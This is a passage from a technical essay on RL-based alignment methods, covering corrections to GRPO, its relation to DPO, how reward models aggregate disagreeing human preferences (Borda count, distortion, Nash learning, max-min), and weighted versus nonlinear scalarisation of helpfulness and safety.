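Two changes to GRPO together recover the RLHF solution. The first multiplies the penalty by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, which corrects the penalty's direction. This change alone restores the exponential form of the RLHF solution, but GRPO still exaggerates small reward gaps. The second subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which restores the size of the gaps.

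DeepSeek has since adopted both changes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the reward minus the group mean as the advantage and corrects the penalty with the probability ratio. DeepSeek says the correction improves stability because the old gradient put unbounded weight on tokens that had become much rarer than under the reference policy, an effect of the π_ref / π term. Vojnovic and Yun's unusual stationary policy therefore applies to the original GRPO and to software that still follows it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

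### Why Dr. GRPO drops the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) separately proposed removing the standard deviation, in a variant called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". The paper's concern was that dividing by it gives some questions too much influence. When nearly all of a model's answers to a question are correct, or nearly all are wrong, the rewards vary little, so dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the advantages.

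In a group of eight with one correct answer, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the advantages. With four correct answers, it is 0.5, and the advantages double. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that this division can enlarge advantages up to about tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives 2 arcsin √p as the quantity GRPO maximises, where p is the chance of answering a question correctly. Without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, GRPO would maximise p itself. Raising p from 1 to 2 per cent adds about four times as much to the arcsine score as raising it from 50 to 51 per cent. Some developers may want that extra emphasis on very hard questions, but the formula puts equal emphasis on questions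 the model almost always gets right.

Dr. GRPO removes a second division, by response length. The original method averages over the tokens in each response, so each token counts for less in a long response than in a short one. This favours short responses among correct answers, but it also means that each token of a wrong 1,000-token response is penalised only a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token response with the same advantage, so the model can drift towards long wrong answers.

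*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested the changes by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. The experiment changed both divisions together, and response length is mainly evidence about the effect of dividing by length, so the results provide less evidence on whether dividing by the standard deviation harms learning.

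For graded rewards, removing that division also preserves the size of the differences between scores. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 now give advantages of ±0.4, and rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 give ±0.01. However, the scale of the reward matters again, so prompts with widely spread scores have more influence than those with closely spaced ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also omits the KL penalty, on the grounds that a rule that checks the final answer, unlike a learned reward model, stays reliable however far the policy moves. That argument does not apply to rewards learned from human preferences.

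### How close is two-response GRPO to DPO?

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is "secretly" a form of DPO. Both are contrastive, meaning each update raises the probability of some responses to a prompt and lowers that of others. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update is proportional to the average gradient for the correct answers minus the average for the wrong ones. With two responses, this reduces to a single pair, as in DPO, except that the policy has just written both answers and a checker has labelled them. If both are right or both wrong, GRPO skips the pair.

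The test compared groups of 2 with groups of 16 by training three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measuring their accuracy on five benchmarks. Both versions used 512 responses per update, so the smaller groups covered 256 prompts instead of 32. Groups of 2 reached 98.1 per cent of the average performance of groups of 16, with 12.5 per cent of the generated responses and 21 per cent of the training time. The results varied, however. After training on one dataset, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.6 per cent on the AMC 2023 benchmark with groups of 2 and 61.8 per cent with groups of 16. After training on another dataset, it scored 64.8 per cent with groups of 2 and 69.7 per cent with groups of 16.

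This is good evidence that GRPO can work without large groups, but weak evidence about DPO, which was not in the comparison. Right-or-wrong rewards also make the main weakness of small groups impossible to see, because when every gap between a better and a worse answer is exactly 1, keeping only the sign of the gap loses nothing. Wu and colleagues leave graded rewards to future work, so the experiment does not show that two responses would be enough when one answer is slightly clearer and another is dangerously wrong.

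A theorem in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) makes the connection between GRPO and DPO more exact. If responses are scored only as correct or wrong and there is no clipping, GRPO's gradient for a group of any size is a weighted average of differences between a correct and a wrong response. DPO's gradient consists of the same kind of differences with other positive weights. DPO reduces a pair's weight as its implicit rewards come to rank the two responses correctly. GRPO's weights depend on how many responses in the group were correct, so a pair can keep its full weight however often the model has already learned from similar pairs.

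Gaikwad (2025) proves in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent in general. DPO's loss for a pair of responses depends only on those two, while GRPO's also depends on the rest of the group, so no change of notation can turn GRPO's loss into DPO's. In Gaikwad's example, the gap between two responses' advantages is 2.0 when they are alone and falls to 0.89 when two others join them, because the wider spread of rewards increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

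The source of the responses also matters in practice. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simpler method, in which a model learns to imitate its own correct answers. One version took the answers from the initial model, as DPO did in that project, and the other took them from the current model as it trained, as GRPO does. They performed similarly at first, but the second was clearly better later in training, when the current model's answers differed more from the initial model's. A version of DPO that regularly collected new pairs from the current model could have the same advantage.

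The last table compares the two methods in their original forms.

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Pairs of existing responses, with a label for the preferred one | Prompts, and a reward that can score new responses |
| Source of responses | A fixed dataset | The policy, as training proceeds |
| Assumes | Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one reward for everybody | The reward already measures what people want |
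| Strength of an update | Greatest when the implicit rewards put a pair in the wrong order | Depends on the distance from the group's mean, in standard deviations |
| Discards | Who chose, why, and how much they cared | The level and scale of the rewards in a group; with two responses, everything except their order |

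## What one reward does when people disagree

DPO and most reward models fitted to human comparisons assume that one reward explains everybody's choices. That assumption can fail even when every person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Of three possible answers to the question about the wasps' nest, A has clear steps and a warning about stings, B has clear steps but no warning, and C has neither. Suppose half the labellers give a warning 3 points of reward and don't care about clarity, while the other half give clarity 3 points and don't care about warnings. The labellers who want warnings choose A over B 95 per cent of the time and the others choose at random, so the pooled figure is 73 per cent. The pooled figure for B over C is also 73 per cent, because only the labellers who want clarity prefer B. Both halves choose A over C 95 per cent of the time, but a single reward that predicts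 73 per cent for the first two comparisons must predict 88 per cent for this one.

The logistic curve flattens as the gap between two rewards grows, so averaging people's choice probabilities gives a different result from applying the curve to their average reward gap. Training still returns the closest-fitting reward it can find, and that reward has a known meaning.

### Why the fitted reward follows a Borda count

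*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller was. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating another response from the dataset.

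The reason is visible in the Bradley–Terry loss. Setting its derivative to zero gives a condition for every response a:

average over b of σ(r_a − r_b) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The left side is the win rate that the rewards predict for a, and the right side is its actual win rate. The left side rises with r_a, so the response with the higher win rate must have the higher reward. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO, where the ranking applies to the implicit rewards.

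If people always choose the response they like better, each person adds to a response's count the share of alternatives they like less, however strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grants lowers satisfaction by 1 point for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20 per cent. A response that mentions them then raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points but loses four comparisons out of five.

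Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average satisfaction still give the same ranking when people disagree, provided that people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Careless labelling may roughly meet this condition, but a lasting difference between rich and poor applicants does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the two rankings can differ even when most people prefer the response with the higher average in every pair. However, it is not obvious that strong feelings should always count for more, since a small group with extreme wishes could then dominate.

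Borda count also gives labellers a reason to vote strategically. A labeller who wants full instructions to win can mark the closest rival as worse than an obviously bad answer, which lowers the rival's win rate.

### A narrow win for the medium summary

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. The first strongly prefers long summaries, the second strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The Borda counts below are for data in which all three lengths are equally common.

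| Summary | First type's reward | Second type's reward | Third type's reward | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | **1.33** | 49.9% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | **50.2%** |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | **1.33** | 49.9% |

Against a short summary, the medium one wins 73 per cent of the time with the first and third types and 5 per cent with the second. The average is 50.3 per cent, and the result against a long summary is the same. When a medium summary replaces a short one, the second type loses 3 points and the other two gain 1 point each. But a win rate cannot fall below zero, so the 3-point loss lowers the average win rate slightly less than the two 1-point gains raise it.

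Because the example is symmetrical, one Bradley–Terry reward fits the pooled choices exactly, and it puts the medium summary only 0.013 above the others. With β at 0.04 and a reference policy that produces all three lengths equally often, DPO's optimal policy produces a medium summary 41 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. A policy trained on the average reward would almost never produce a medium one. DPO's main failure here is treating two strongly held preferences as a near-tie. The medium summary's lead would equal one standard error only after about 25,000 comparisons of a pair, so in a real dataset chance would probably decide the winner.

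### When the mix of data decides the ranking

Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the users give responses X, Y and Z rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average reward at 5, compared with 4.5 for X and 4 for Z. Y also beats X in 50.2 per cent of comparisons and Z in 52.0 per cent. But X beats Z more often than Y does, in 57.5 per cent of comparisons.

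Suppose X and Y are equally common in the data. If Z makes up 2 per cent of the responses, Y leads X by 50.14 to 50.05 per cent. If Z makes up 4 per cent, X leads Y by 50.20 to 50.18 per cent, even though Y beats both X and Z head to head. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and more labels would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number.

The margins are again very small, so Shirali and colleagues looked for similar reversals in Pew Research Center surveys. In one, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four options that ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Borda count put the third option first, although each political group ranked it only second or third. The average reward favoured "not at all likely", which Republicans ranked first and people with no party leaning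 ranked second. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between alternatives changed the Borda winner.

A different sampling of alternatives could change the Borda ranking in 306 of 1,519 survey questions, about a fifth, and the top option in 136. These figures are also calculated from survey answers, with rewards inferred from how often each group chose each option. They show that real disagreements can produce such reversals, but not how often this happens with responses from a language model.

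### How much average satisfaction can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average satisfaction and what a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that a method can achieve only half the best possible average. In their model, each person's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and the chance of preferring one response to another is σ(k × the difference in satisfaction), where k describes how consistently people choose what they like better. At k = 5, someone choosing between a perfect and a worthless response picks the perfect one 99.3 per cent of the time.

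Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose k is 5 and 20 per cent of people get a satisfaction of 1 from one special response and 0 from any other. The remaining 80 per cent get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from any other. Average satisfaction is 0.2 for the special response and 0.08 for each of the others, yet the special response wins almost exactly half its comparisons. With one comparison per person, no method can tell which response is special.

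For large k, this unavoidable distortion is about k/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the single reward with a game, reaches the unavoidable minimum. RLHF and DPO have the same distortion as each other in this analysis. Without a KL constraint, their distortion is at least about k for large k and at most the square of the minimum.

| k | Unavoidable distortion, matched by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO without a KL constraint |
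|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with k. The proof uses three responses, A, B and C. Nearly everyone loves C, slightly likes A and gets nothing from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Both A and B usually lose to C, but the minority gives B a few extra wins. If almost all comparisons involve C, these wins give B a higher reward than A. C would be the best choice, but the reference policy almost never gives it and the constraint keeps it rare, so training moves the policy towards B. With k at 10, a minority of 2 people in 10,000 is enough to cause this, and average satisfaction with B is about 1/500 of that with A.

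That example is extreme because C has to appear more than 20,000 times as often in the comparisons as A or B, while being almost absent from the reference policy's responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) shows that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. In its analysis of RLHF with bounded rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to k, the best possible rate, when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself. With a mismatch, the bound in a representative case also grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two sets of probabilities.

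The exponential result is therefore a concern about data more than about RLHF. It is most relevant to projects that train on public comparisons of other models' responses. This reassurance does not automatically apply to DPO, which has no separate reward model whose scores could be limited. It also does not remove the separate loss that Zhao and colleagues found, which can occur even when everyone agrees.

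### Nash learning as a game between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes two responses together and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two players then each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the chance that its response wins. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the version with a KL penalty:

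payoff = chance of winning − β · KL(own policy ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(opponent's policy ‖ π_ref)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

A single reward and a Nash policy differ most clearly when preferences form a cycle. In an example adapted from Munos and colleagues, 30 per cent of people prefer B to A, 35 per cent prefer A to C and 35 per cent prefer C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs and chooses at random. B then beats A 65 per cent of the time, while A beats C and C beats B 67.5 per cent of the time. A has the highest Borda count, so RLHF with a negligible penalty always gives A. The Nash policy gives A 35 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and C 30 per cent. If the first group grew to slightly more than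 a third of people, RLHF would switch entirely to B, while the Nash policy would barely change.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. This is a reason to take cycles seriously, though a cycle among poor responses would matter little. Randomising does not fully resolve disagreement, because each user still receives one response, which may be the one they like least.

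Nash learning has a guarantee on average satisfaction because its equilibrium policy must win at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average satisfaction. Gölz and colleagues show that a policy with far lower average satisfaction could not do this. The guarantee holds for any mix of comparison pairs, as long as each pair appears in the data.

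The method takes more computation than scoring responses one at a time. Each Nash-MD update compares a response from the current policy with one from a blend of the current and reference policies. A related method, in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), leaves the model unchanged and searches for an equilibrium among N sampled responses, which takes a number of preference queries proportional to N². For 64 responses, that means 2,016 distinct pairs instead of 64 scores. Munos and colleagues tested their training method on summarising text, with another language model as the judge, so their experiment is weak evidence of how well it serves people who are known to disagree.

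Gaikwad argues that Nash-MD's loss still relies on Bradley–Terry-style comparisons and amounts to the same objective as DPO's. But the two methods have different exact solutions when preferences form a cycle. In the example above, DPO favours A, while the Nash policy mixes all three responses.

### The average or the worst-off group?

Nash learning avoids a single reward, but many developers want one and must decide how to combine different people's rewards. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of these rewards (plus a constant) gives a ranking that the preferences determine. They favour the plain average because unequal weights need a justification.

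Their argument depends on comparisons revealing only differences between rewards. Suppose one group gives A and B rewards of 4 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 2. A rule that protects the worse-off group chooses B, because B's lower reward is 1 and A's is 0. Now add 5 to both of the second group's rewards. Every choice probability stays the same, but the lower reward is now 4 for A and 1 for B, so the rule chooses A. A's average reward is half a point higher than B's in both cases.

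*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a rule. The method first sorts people into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting the models, and repeating. It then finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, trains the policy for that group with PPO, and checks again which group is worst off. Sorting requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

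They tested this with users simulated by GPT-4. When the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's comparisons fell from 70.4 to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy on the majority's rose from 66.8 to 71.6 per cent. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Tulu 2 and measured how often its answers beat the original model's. For one pair of groups, the results were:

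| Training | Win rate, majority group | Win rate, minority group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| One reward, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The max-min model appears to have learned from equal numbers of users, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the minority gains 8 points instead of 15, and the test used only 50 prompts. The simulated groups also had clear-cut preferences, which made them easy to tell apart.

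Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that RLHF with one reward must fall short of a group's ideal policy, and that the gap is larger for small or unusual groups. They call this an impossibility result. But the ideal policy is tailored to that group, so when two groups want opposite things, a max-min policy must also fall short for at least one of them.

The two positions are mathematically close. *MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min objective amounts to a weighted sum whose weights are chosen to minimise the total rather than fixed in advance. Max-min supporters could answer Shirali and colleagues by measuring each group's improvement over the reference policy, which cancels any constant added to that group's reward. They would then have to judge whether a group that the reference policy served badly deserves a larger improvement than the others.

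The average isn't neutral either, because under the Bradley–Terry model, people who choose more consistently appear to have larger rewards and therefore count for more. Shirali and colleagues accept that how to combine preferences is ultimately a social and political choice, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Max-min gives the worst-off group complete priority, however small it is and however much everyone else loses as a result.

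### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Both the average and max-min need information that ordinary preference datasets lack. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from even unlimited anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend this to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley–Terry. They also prove that no standard estimator can recover how widely people's reward gaps vary.

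Linking two labels from the same person helps distinguish disagreement from indecision. Suppose half of all labels favour A over B. If everyone is undecided, a quarter of people asked twice will choose A both times, but if half the population firmly prefers A and the other half B, half will. Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to estimate how much preferences vary between people and add a correction to DPO's loss. In a small simulation, this moved the policy towards the one that maximises average reward, though the result was still an approximation.

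An exact correction is possible if every type of user labels every pair. When all the types agree, the odds that they chose A over B are the product of their individual odds. Each type's log-odds equal its reward gap between A and B, so multiplying the odds adds the gaps, and the sum of everyone's rewards can be recovered from the unanimous labels. But this discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any DPO-like loss that reliably finds the best policy must do the same. If ten types each independently had an equal chance of choosing either response, only one pair in 512 would be usable.

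Shirali and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with simulated users who preferred different lengths. DPO's implicit rewards agreed with the true average on 67.4 per cent of test pairs when trained on anonymous labels and 71.7 per cent when trained on unanimous ones. For a separate reward model, the figures were 89.6 and 93.9 per cent. They therefore suggest fitting a reward model for each type of user, averaging the scores and using the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This uses every label but requires training and storing several models.

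Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement without knowing who gave each label. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They trained it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 77 per cent for the harmlessness labels and only 53 per cent for the two combined.

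The range can also make a reward more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time. Scoring each response near the bottom of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The method must assume how scores are distributed, because anonymous labels do not determine this, so it is more useful for flagging disagreement than for measuring it.

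### Which results apply to GRPO

If GRPO's reward comes from a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled comparisons, that reward already ranks responses by Borda count and depends on the mix of alternatives in the data before GRPO starts. GRPO is also subject to the limits of anonymous data and to the unavoidable distortion when each person gives only one comparison, because both hold for any method.

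The upper bounds on RLHF's distortion do not automatically apply to GRPO, because the original version converges to a different policy from RLHF, as Vojnovic and Yun showed. In the summary example, the reward for medium length was only 0.013 higher than for the others. By their formula, with groups of two and β at 0.04, GRPO would give medium summaries 97 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for RLHF or DPO. The corrected version of GRPO, which has the same solution as RLHF, would avoid this exaggeration but keep the Borda ranking.

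If a judge compared two responses directly, GRPO could in principle settle on a mixture of responses when preferences form a cycle. With such a judge and groups of two responses, the original GRPO stops changing the policy only when no response beats the current policy by a margin of more than β, which is an approximate Nash equilibrium. Training might not reach that point, because two policies that keep adapting to each other can loop without converging.

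Work on GRPO for diverse users has so far concentrated on personalisation. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that normalising within a group favours dominant preferences. Their method, P-GRPO, sorts users into clusters and calculates the advantage from the cluster's past rewards:

advantage = (reward − cluster's past mean) / cluster's past standard deviation

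In P-GRPO's equations, all the responses in a group are for the same user. Subtracting the group's mean already removes any difference in average reward between clusters, so using the cluster's mean instead mainly affects noise. The more important change is that P-GRPO divides by the spread of rewards that is normal for that kind of user. GRPO divides by the spread within one group, which enlarges trivial gaps.

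Wang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on predicting which of four films a person would watch next. The model was right 65.77 per cent of the time when trained with P-GRPO and 63.79 per cent with GRPO. Training with ten clusters also worked better than training with one, which suggests that the clusters contributed to the gain. But P-GRPO requires each user's cluster to be known during training, and each prediction in this test had a correct answer for that user. A reward model trained on anonymous, pooled comparisons gives a response the same score for every user, so P-GRPO could not recover the differences between users that the pooling had removed.

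## Which trade-offs a single score can express

Even when everyone agrees on how helpful and how safe each response is, somebody has to combine the two scores, usually with a weighted sum. The common objection that no choice of weights can reach certain good compromises is correct about single responses, but mostly wrong about the average results of a policy that can vary its responses. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises this objection for language models, and Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) raise it for robots in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*.

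### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose the question about the wasps' nest has three possible answers, with scores from 0 to 1. In the last column, w is the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w is the weight on safety.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless: full instructions, no safety advice | 1 | 0 | w |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Partial: small nests only, brief safety advice | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

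Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the partial answer never has the highest weighted score. Yet it is on the Pareto front of these three answers, because it is safer than the reckless answer and more helpful than the refusal. On a graph of the two scores, it lies below the straight line joining the other two, in a non-convex part of the front. If it had scored 0.6 on both, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted score for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

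But a policy that gives the reckless answer half the time and refuses the other half averages 0.5 on both objectives, which beats the partial answer on both. So if only averages matter, nothing is lost when optimising the weighted sum rules out the partial answer. A model could do this without randomising if many prompts offered the same choice, by answering half of them recklessly and refusing the rest.

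### Why mixing fills the gaps

The example follows from a general result that Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Choosing between two policies by a coin toss before each response gives average scores halfway between theirs, and a biased coin gives any other point on the line segment between them. The achievable averages therefore form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. In the wasp example the set is a triangle, and its Pareto front is the edge from the reckless answer to the refusal.

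For any point on the Pareto front of a convex set of achievable points, the points that would beat it on both objectives form a second convex set. The two sets don't overlap, so a straight line can separate them. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than the original point. The same argument works with more than two objectives.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* notes that the relation between a network's parameters and its scores is highly non-convex. This can make a good policy hard to find, and a limited network may be unable to represent a particular mixture. A developer could still train two models and choose between them at random for each request.

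Grand-Clément also considers the case where each objective has its own environment, for example when two kinds of user reply differently to the same message. The set of achievable averages is still convex if the policy can use the whole history, as a language model does when it reads the conversation so far. However, finding the best policy for given weights can then be computationally intractable.

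A compromise can have the highest weighted score without being the only option that does. With equal weights, every mixture of the reckless answer and the refusal scores 0.5, so the even mixture ties with both extremes. With any other weights, one extreme scores highest. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the same geometry in long-running control problems, where the front consists of flat faces. Policies that never randomise sit at the corners, and the points between them require mixtures.

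A KL penalty breaks such ties. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that, under certain regularity conditions, each choice of weights then has exactly one best policy, and varying the weights reaches the entire front. Each objective here is an average reward minus the penalty, so this front differs slightly from that of the rewards alone. The next table applies the RLHF solution to the wasp example, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives all three answers equally often.

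| Weight on helpfulness | Share of reckless answers | Average helpfulness | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 79% | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 94% | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Raising an objective's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 can change the policy drastically, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 hardly matters, so putting 60 per cent of the weight on helpfulness does not make a model 60 per cent helpful. Jiang and colleagues' method estimates how quickly the results change with the weights, then chooses weights that give evenly spaced compromises. In their tests, which included language models, it covered the Pareto front more evenly than the alternatives.

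### When every answer has to be good enough

Under the alternating policy, a homeowner who asks once about wasps gets an answer that is either dangerous or useless, and no homeowner gets one that matches the average of 0.5.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning has two criteria for this choice. Both use a scalarisation, here called the utility function u:

- scalarised expected returns: u(average scores)
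- expected scalarised returns: average of u(scores)

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes many videos with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company cares about its average power use and delay, so it should compute those averages before applying the utility function. The patient cares about the outcome of that one treatment, so the utility function should be applied to each possible outcome before averaging.

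With a weighted sum, both criteria give the same result. With a nonlinear utility function, such as the lower of the two scores, they can disagree:

| Policy | Average scores | Lower of the averages | Average of the lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half reckless, half refusals | 0.5 and 0.5 | **0.5** | 0 |
| Always partial | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** |

Averages may be the right measure for something like political balance across thousands of essays, but not for safety advice to one person. Sometimes both the average and the individual case matter. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that assigns three workers to tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day, a moderate total over a month or a small average dose over years can each harm a worker. The best work schedule depends on which of these the company tries to limit, and Mertens and colleagues argue that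 existing methods cannot handle all of them at once. A developer who cared about single answers, whole conversations and effects on all users would face a similar problem.

### Giving GRPO a nonlinear score

The lower of the two scores is 0 for the reckless answer, 0 for the refusal and 0.4 for the partial answer. It is still one number per response, so GRPO can use it without any change to the algorithm. Suppose a group contains two reckless answers, one refusal and one partial answer:

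| Answer | Equal-weight score | Advantage | Lower score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless (each) | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Partial | 0.4 | −1.73 | 0.4 | 1.73 |

Changing the scoring rule exactly reverses the update. DPO could learn the same preference from labellers who judge each answer by its weaker quality.

Nonlinear scores cause more trouble in other kinds of reinforcement learning. Hayes and colleagues explain that many methods rely on splitting the value of a decision into an immediate reward and the value of what follows, and that this split fails when the utility function is nonlinear. GRPO avoids the problem when it scores only the finished response.

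*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that a single reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express most multi-objective or risk-sensitive tasks. In text generation, the current state includes everything written so far, so a reward given at the end can apply any rule to the scores of the whole response, but it cannot apply a nonlinear rule to averages over many responses.

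Taking the lower of the two scores treats 0.4 and 0.4 as equal to 0.4 and 0.9, although the second pair is clearly better. GRPO also learns nothing from a group that contains only reckless answers and refusals, because they all score zero.

Tchebycheff scalarisation is more flexible. It measures how far each score falls short of the best possible, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and penalises the response by the largest result. In the wasp example, the partial answer wins if the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625. The reckless answer wins above that range and the refusal wins below it, so every answer on this front can be selected by changing the weight.

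Developers of language models have tried nonlinear rules, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), but weighted sums remain the norm. Most of the evidence on how well training works with nonlinear rules comes from other areas, and it is mixed. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective reinforcement learning, found a smoothed Tchebycheff rule the most robust on strongly non-convex fronts, though the rule needs an estimate of the best possible scores. Murillo-González and colleagues warn that fixed Tchebycheff rules often make training unstable. Their method uses a smoother version whenever the objectives pull the policy in conflicting directions.

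*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that every nonlinear rule tested with PPO made training unstable. One rule replaced the weighted sum of the losses for each objective with a nonlinear combination, which interfered with PPO's clipping. Combining the scores before GRPO calculates its advantages leaves the loss in its usual form, so the PPO result may not apply.

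The main limitation is that somebody must choose the scoring rule before training. For example, a rule that uses the lower of the two scores ranks an answer with 0.4 for both helpfulness and safety above one with 0.39 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a ranking few people would want.

The right trade-off can also change. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that must balance passengers' time against pollution. Both have a cost in money, but the price of pollution credits changes constantly, and computing a new plan every day may be infeasible. Planners could instead compute a set of policies in advance and select one when they know the price. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language model trained for one trade-off needs retraining for another, but that training many models in advance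 takes a great deal of computation.

### Goals that no reward per response can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected total of a single reward can capture everything people mean by goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which conditions a goal must meet for a single reward to capture it, without confirming or rejecting the hypothesis. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) lists these conditions as completeness, transitivity, independence, continuity and a condition on how delay affects value. Transitivity rules out the cycles that can arise in group preferences. The other conditions exclude some goals that a single sensible person might have.

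Completeness means that, for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Suppose an expert cannot choose between the reckless answer and the refusal. A single score has to treat this as a tie, which any small improvement would break. If the reckless answer gained 0.1 for safety, it would score higher, but the expert might still be unable to choose. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that expressing a goal as a reward rules out incomparable options.

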